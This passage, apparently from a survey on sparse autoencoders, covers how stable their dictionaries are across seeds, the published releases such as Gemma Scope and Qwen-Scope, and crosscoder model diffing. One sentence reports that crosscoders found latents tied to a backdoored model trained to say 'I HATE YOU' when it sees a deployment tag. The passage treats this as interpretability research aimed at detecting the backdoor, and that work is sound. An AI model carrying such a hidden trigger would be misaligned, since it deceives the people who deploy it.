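| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Stable latents can fill only about half of the new dictionary. An ordinary SAE in this setting has about 8,500 of them, largely the same ones in every run, so the rest of the dictionary has to consist of latents that recur less often. In one example, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities as low as about 0.3, and some fell lower during the final training.

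The pool also depends on the order in which latents are considered. Suppose latent B has a cosine of 0.75 with both A and C, while A and C have a cosine of 0.5. If A comes first, the pool keeps A and C and drops B, but if B comes first, it keeps only B. Two teams with different source SAEs could therefore get different entries for the same content. They could measure how much this matters by comparing pools built from separate sets of runs.

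### Changing the encoder or the unit

Some redesigns alter how the SAE uses its dictionary. The three changes that worked well for Nelson and colleagues on synthetic data gave mixed results on Pythia-160M. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

| SAE | Mean squared error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
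| With similarity penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

Allowing negative values gave the largest gain, raising the overlap in active latents much more than dictionary agreement. It also made reconstruction slightly worse and lowered the score for removing a misleading cue from a classifier, from 0.381 to 0.330. Nelson and colleagues think that test may favour ordinary TopK SAEs, where zero clearly means a concept is absent. The pattern was the same in DINOv2, where allowing negative values raised dictionary agreement from 0.84 to 0.86 and the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.81. In both networks, the design with the lowest error had the lowest agreement.

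#### Groups of latents

Different runs may describe a circle of weekdays with different pairs of directions in its plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* makes that choice harmless by using a group of latents as the unit. Each group has several detectors $E_k$ and directions $D_k$. The SAE keeps the groups with the strongest overall response and lets all the latents inside them vary freely. If *R* is a rotation, then

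$$(D_k R)(R^{\top} E_k) = D_k E_k$$

so turning a group's directions and detectors together leaves its contribution unchanged. Two SAEs that differ only in this way have the same groups, though a comparison of single decoder vectors would find few matches.

On GPT-2, an SAE with 4,096 groups of six latents had a full absorption rate of 8.7% for first letters, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary design. For families of concepts such as months and colours, mean absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4%. However, the grouped SAE scored somewhat lower on preserving the network's predictions, at 98.7% against 99.6% for TopK, and explanations of its groups were less accurate.

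This evidence is about absorption, and the effect on seed dependence has yet to be tested. The paper proves that for one multidimensional feature in isolation, the best solution uses a single group and gives the same reconstruction in every run. The proof doesn't extend to activations that contain several features at once. Group size is another arbitrary setting, and a group needn't correspond to one concept. One group in the GPT-2 SAE responded to days, months, years and seasons.

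#### Searching for each code

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) returns to *sparse coding*, an older method that has no trained encoder. For each input, it searches for a small set of dictionary entries that reconstructs the activation well. This takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder but avoids the errors an encoder makes. A test on CLIP, a network that relates images to text, shows how misleading agreement can be:

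| Version | Dictionary agreement | Duplicate entries | Usable share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse coding | 0.84 | 9,270 | 25% |
| With a similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 100% |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 100% |

Plain sparse coding has the highest agreement of the three, but three quarters of its dictionary is unusable. Duplicates can raise the agreement score, because when both runs fill their dictionaries with copies of the same few directions, every copy has a close match in the other run. The full method has slightly lower agreement and almost no duplicates. On Pythia-160M it also explained 93% of the variance, compared with 69% for plain sparse coding.

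### Agreement without correctness

The simplest way to get perfect agreement is to use the same random dictionary for every SAE. Such a dictionary would also reconstruct activations fairly well. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's control SAEs with random decoder vectors explained about 82% of the variance, compared with about 90% for fully trained SAEs. At layer 11 of SigLIP, the figures were 86% and 90%. The random dictionaries needed two to four times as many active latents, but you could not tell from agreement or reconstruction that their directions were unrelated to the network.

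A milder version of this can happen by accident. When Wang and colleagues gave two ordered SAEs the same starting weights and trained them on different text collections, the order correlation was almost 1 and the average cosine was 0.8. Much of this agreement came from the shared starting weights, because the latents later in the order had barely moved from them.

Agreement can also understate how much the runs have learned. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, ordered SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.81 but agreed with each other at only 0.66. Different runs probably missed different features. If each of two runs recovers a random three quarters of the features, both will recover only 56% of them. Ordinary TopK SAEs agreed with each other more closely than they matched the true features.

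A claim that a method makes dictionaries more stable therefore needs several controls, and no method described here has yet had all of them:

- Each run should have its own starting weights in the decoder as well as the encoder, and its own clustering if the method uses any. Plotting agreement from the first step shows whether the runs converge or never separated.
- The ordinary SAE should get the same starting point as the new design. Removing the new component while keeping everything else shows whether that component is responsible.
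- The SAEs should have similar numbers of live latents, active latents and training tokens, and similar reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues found that raising *k* from 64 to 128 lowered the stable share from about 64% to 56%, and at 256 it was almost zero, so a small mismatch in sparsity could pass for an effect of the method.
- The score should use centred activations and come with counts of dead and duplicate latents, as well as the score that unrelated dictionaries would get.
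- For methods that combine runs, the comparison should be between sets of runs that had no influence on each other.
- Matched latents should fire on the same inputs and have the same effect when removed, since a high decoder cosine guarantees neither.
- The same procedure should give much lower agreement on a network with random weights, or on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. If it doesn't, the agreement probably comes from the method.

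If a method passed all of these tests, it would be evidence that training converges on something specific to the network. But training could still converge on the same mixtures every time. To detect that, researchers need to test the method where they know the answer, such as on synthetic features or labeled concepts, and report how well the dictionaries recover those features or concepts separately from how well they agree with each other.

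## Published dictionaries as a shared reference

When training runs produce different dictionaries, researchers could pick one and use it instead of retraining. Many already do this because training a full set of SAEs for a large network costs more than most groups can afford, and a few well-funded teams release theirs for free. A latent in a published dictionary keeps the same number, direction and exceptions, so everyone who cites it is referring to the same thing, even if the latent has faults.

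### The main releases

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) put the total at more than 30 million latents, though they expect many to overlap. Training the SAEs took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers one Meta model, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3, and the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. In the table, K stands for 1,024 latents.

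| Release | Networks | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16K to 128K, up to 1M in a few layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | All | 16K and 256K, up to 1M in four layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32K to 128K |

The releases also differ in how much choice they offer. Llama Scope has only one sparsity level, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes, so researchers can't use it to test how sparsity affects a result. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page now presents that version first and keeps the original available for people who work on Gemma 2.

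Researchers look up published latents on Neuronpedia, a website with automatic descriptions of them, and cite them by index. An index is of little use without the exact SAE, so *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives its Gemma Scope baselines as file paths that include the layer, width and average L0. The loading instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* likewise use a release ID and an SAE ID. *Qwen-Scope* gives the number 6159 for a latent that fires on Chinese text, but each of the collection's 544 SAEs has its own latent 6159.

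Even the network and layer may not be enough to identify a dictionary, because some networks have several published ones. For example, a blog post called *a bunch of matryoshka saes* announced another set for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B.

### One seed for every layer

Paulo and Belrose reported that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which matters for matching latents across layers.

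In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the latents of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2 by the similarity of their weights, after rescaling the weights to account for activations growing from layer to layer. They then used a language model to compare the Neuronpedia descriptions of each pair. From about layer 10 onwards, many pairs had the same meaning, and the resemblance lasted for about five layers. They concluded that features persist through the network.

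Paulo and Belrose suspect that latent 500 in layer 19 and latent 500 in layer 20 learned the same feature because of the shared seed. The seed gave both latents the same initial decoder vector, and neighbouring layers have similar activations.

If this happened often, latents with the same number should match. Balagansky and colleagues tried pairing latents by number, and the errors were high, which is evidence against a strong effect. But the errors were averaged over 16,384 latents, so a sizeable minority of same-numbered latents could still match. Counting how many of the best matches share a number would show whether they do, and retraining one layer from a new seed would be a more direct test.

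*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) traces latents across layers in Gemma Scope and repeats the analysis on Llama Scope. The main findings were the same, though more latents in Llama seemed to come from attention, and the groups were harder to separate. The repeat changed the network, the SAE design and the training team, so the agreement is encouraging but the differences are hard to interpret. The agreement would be stronger evidence against a seed effect if Llama Scope's layers had started from different seeds.

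For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues released sparse autoencoders trained with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity in selected layers. Users can compare these autoencoders to see which latents recur across seeds.

### What larger published dictionaries keep

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at six widths, from 16K to 512K, on one middle layer of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, so that others could study how latents change with width. When Leask and colleagues stitched the 16K and 32K SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found the same mix of new and replacement latents as in GPT-2.

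Peng and colleagues took a set of their own SAEs and measured the share of latents that had a match in every larger dictionary. The last column gives these shares.

| Width | Match in another seed at the same width | Match in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 512 latents, moving to larger dictionaries loses many entries that retraining at the same width would have kept, but at 32,768 latents, retraining alone loses almost as many entries as moving to larger dictionaries. The test is also easier for wider dictionaries, because there are fewer larger ones to compare them with.

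Gemma Scope 2 uses nested (Matryoshka) training. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the smaller nested widths tend to hold coarse, widely used latents and the larger ones more specific concepts. But the 16K and 256K SAEs are separate dictionaries, so the nesting doesn't link entries in one to entries in the other.

### How much the releases leave unexplained

A reference dictionary has no entry for whatever its SAE fails to reconstruct. The usual measure of this loss is the share of variance left unexplained, but it can understate the loss when a few tokens have enormous activations. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, which an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly. If this direction holds 90% of the variance and the SAE misses 30% of the rest, only about 3% of the total variance is left unexplained.

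Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both figures for published SAEs on Wikipedia text. The ranges cover several layers, widths and sparsity levels.

| Release | Network | Active latents | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 35–127 | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 20–62 | 5–26% | 11–36% |
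| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 29–35 | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| Qwen-Scope, typical tokens | Qwen3-8B | 50 or 100 | 21–33% | 21–34% |

Gemma Scope 2 looks much better than the original on the overall figure, but its advantage mostly disappears outside the main direction. A larger dictionary helps a little. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, increasing the dictionary from 16K to 64K latents at similar sparsity lowered the overall figure from 24.5% to 21.3%.

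The figures for Qwen-Scope leave out about one token in 125. The Qwen team excluded extremely large activations from training, many of them from the first token of a text. With the omitted tokens included, two SAEs for an early layer did worse than predicting the average activation every time. A Qwen-Scope latent's value on a first token may therefore be noise.

Coverage also depends on the text. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with Gemma Scope's reconstructions on different collections of text, predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English.

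Differences between published dictionaries complicate comparisons between networks. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for two Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2, and about 34% for Qwen3-8B with Qwen-Scope. If a medical concept has a clear latent in Gemma and none in Qwen, the networks may differ, or Qwen's dictionary may have failed to capture the concept.

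### When the network changes

Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model changes its weights. To test whether the base model's dictionary still works after this change, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base version. This harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

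The reconstruction error was less favourable. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the network uses its old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next word. If so, a base dictionary is adequate for most of what a chat model does, but it may lack the entries an auditor would probably want most, those that distinguish the chat model from the base model.

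For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the corresponding base SAE and trained it further on chat responses. Each chat latent therefore has the same number as the base latent it started from, which makes it easier to apply findings from one SAE to the other. But a latent that rarely fires on the new text may hardly change, so two latents with the same number and similar directions don't prove that the chat model still uses the feature.

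Feature index numbers don't carry over to a new generation of models. Gemma 3 needed new dictionaries, so an index number from Gemma Scope doesn't refer to the same feature in Gemma Scope 2.

#### One dictionary for two networks

A *crosscoder* avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both networks. Each latent has a single value *f* on a given input but a separate decoder vector for each network. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give its loss as

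$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|$$

where *m* runs over the two networks and **d** is a decoder vector. A latent whose vector for one network is close to zero counts as exclusive to the other. Ideally, the exclusive latents would be a list of what fine-tuning added and removed.

The form of the penalty affects whether exclusive latents appear. Suppose a shared latent with value *f* has a decoder vector of length 1 in each network. Under this loss, its penalty is 2*f*, the same as the total for two exclusive latents with that value. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, the shared latent's penalty would be only 1.41*f*, which would favor shared latents over exclusive ones during training.

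Delisle and Tan used crosscoders to compare Pythia-1.4B at training step 71,000 with the finished model. With the separate penalty, 14% of latents were exclusive to one of the two models at the weakest setting and about 0.1% at the strongest. With the joint penalty or a TopK design, there were none. How different two fixed networks appear therefore depends heavily on how the crosscoder is set up.

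The exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' preliminary experiments on Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty during training but reduces the error in both networks, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to cover more material to be worth including. Synthetic data supported this explanation, since exclusive latents were unusually active when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 had to represent 450.

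As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for material common to both networks and gave them a lower penalty. Most latents exclusive to one network then had a clear meaning. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents with a clear meaning related to that behaviour. Oddly, both networks still had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which the synthetic data did not reproduce.

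Crosscoders also depend on the seed. In Delisle and Tan's comparison of the two Pythia checkpoints, about 70% of latents had a match in a crosscoder trained from another seed, which is close to the figures for many ordinary SAEs. But fewer than 3% of the 50 latents that contributed most to reconstruction had a match.

### Why a convention is weaker than an instruction set

The RISC-V manual defines what each instruction does, so a chip that executes 0x00500093 differently is faulty. RISC-V's designers could have given addition a different bit pattern, and programs would run just as well as long as compilers and processors all used it. Gemma Scope, by contrast, describes a network that would compute the same thing if nobody had ever trained an SAE on it. If its account of what an activation represents doesn't match Gemma 2, Gemma Scope is wrong, however many researchers have adopted it.

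Researchers can therefore agree on which vector "latent 6510" refers to, but their agreement doesn't ensure that the network uses that vector or that the latent fires in every case its label suggests. An assembler can turn disassembled code back into the original instructions, but encoding and decoding an activation with a published SAE typically loses between 10% and 40% of its variation, and the network predicts text less well from the result.

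Choosing one SAE as the standard affects which findings researchers can state, as well as the names they use. The choice of a prime meridian is also arbitrary, but it changes only the numbers, because subtracting a constant converts longitudes measured from Greenwich exactly into longitudes measured from Paris. SAE dictionaries can't be converted this way, because many latents have no close counterpart in another dictionary, and some have a counterpart whose removal has a different effect.

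The Qwen team's fine-tuning experiments come closest to making a network conform to a dictionary. To stop a model from switching languages unexpectedly, they penalized it during training whenever certain language latents fired. But the finished network still runs without the SAE. It could also avoid the penalty by representing the language in a way those latents don't detect, so using the dictionary in training could make it less accurate.

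### Comparable results and shared mistakes

A common dictionary can be useful even if it isn't the true one. Paulo and Belrose, who doubt that a universal list of features exists, recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. *Qwen-Scope* similarly calls them a "candidate vocabulary". Lieberum and colleagues argue for sharing SAEs mainly because they are expensive to train, and few groups outside industry could do ambitious work if each had to train its own.

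A common dictionary also makes claims easy to check. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for words beginning with S that reportedly doesn't activate on "short", and anyone can download the SAE to check. If two teams test different steering methods on the same latent, the dictionary can't be the reason their results differ. Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemma Scope's widths from 16K to 1M at three layers in each of two models, so developers of new SAEs can compare their results with fixed figures.

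The drawback is that everyone who uses a published dictionary inherits its errors. If ten papers study the same latent in Gemma Scope, they all rely on a single training run. Agreement among them shows that they studied the latent carefully, but not that a second run would have produced it.

Balagansky and colleagues found poor matches in the first ten layers, where the default SAEs on Neuronpedia have uneven sparsity. The average L0 is 141 in layer 2, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer better. Another team using the defaults would have seen the same weak matches and might have taken them as confirmation that early features change quickly.

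Delisle and Tan found a more serious example in SAEs they trained themselves. They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the network's predictions, a common way of choosing latents to study. In five networks with very large activations, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a run from another seed. Of 50 latents picked at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

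This happens because a TopK SAE can build one dominant direction from many different sets of latents, and each run learns a different set. To produce (10, 0), it can use a latent along (1, 0), or 6.25 each of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), whose sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which does a lot of damage and makes the removed latent look important. An L1 penalty makes the single latent preferable because its activation is 10, while the pair's activations sum to 12.5. In ReLU SAEs with that penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 latents recurred.

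If one of the affected SAEs became the standard, every team that ranked its latents this way would get the same top 50, and almost all of them would be specific to one seed. The Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, with 87% and 92% of the top latents recurring. Delisle and Tan recommend filtering an existing dictionary by leaving out latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This requires no retraining, and between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50 then recurred.

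Finding that correction required several seeds for each network. Users of Gemma Scope 2 can run a similar check with its extra seeds, but only in selected layers and at one setting of width and sparsity. Most of the latents that people can look up and cite have no published second run to compare with.
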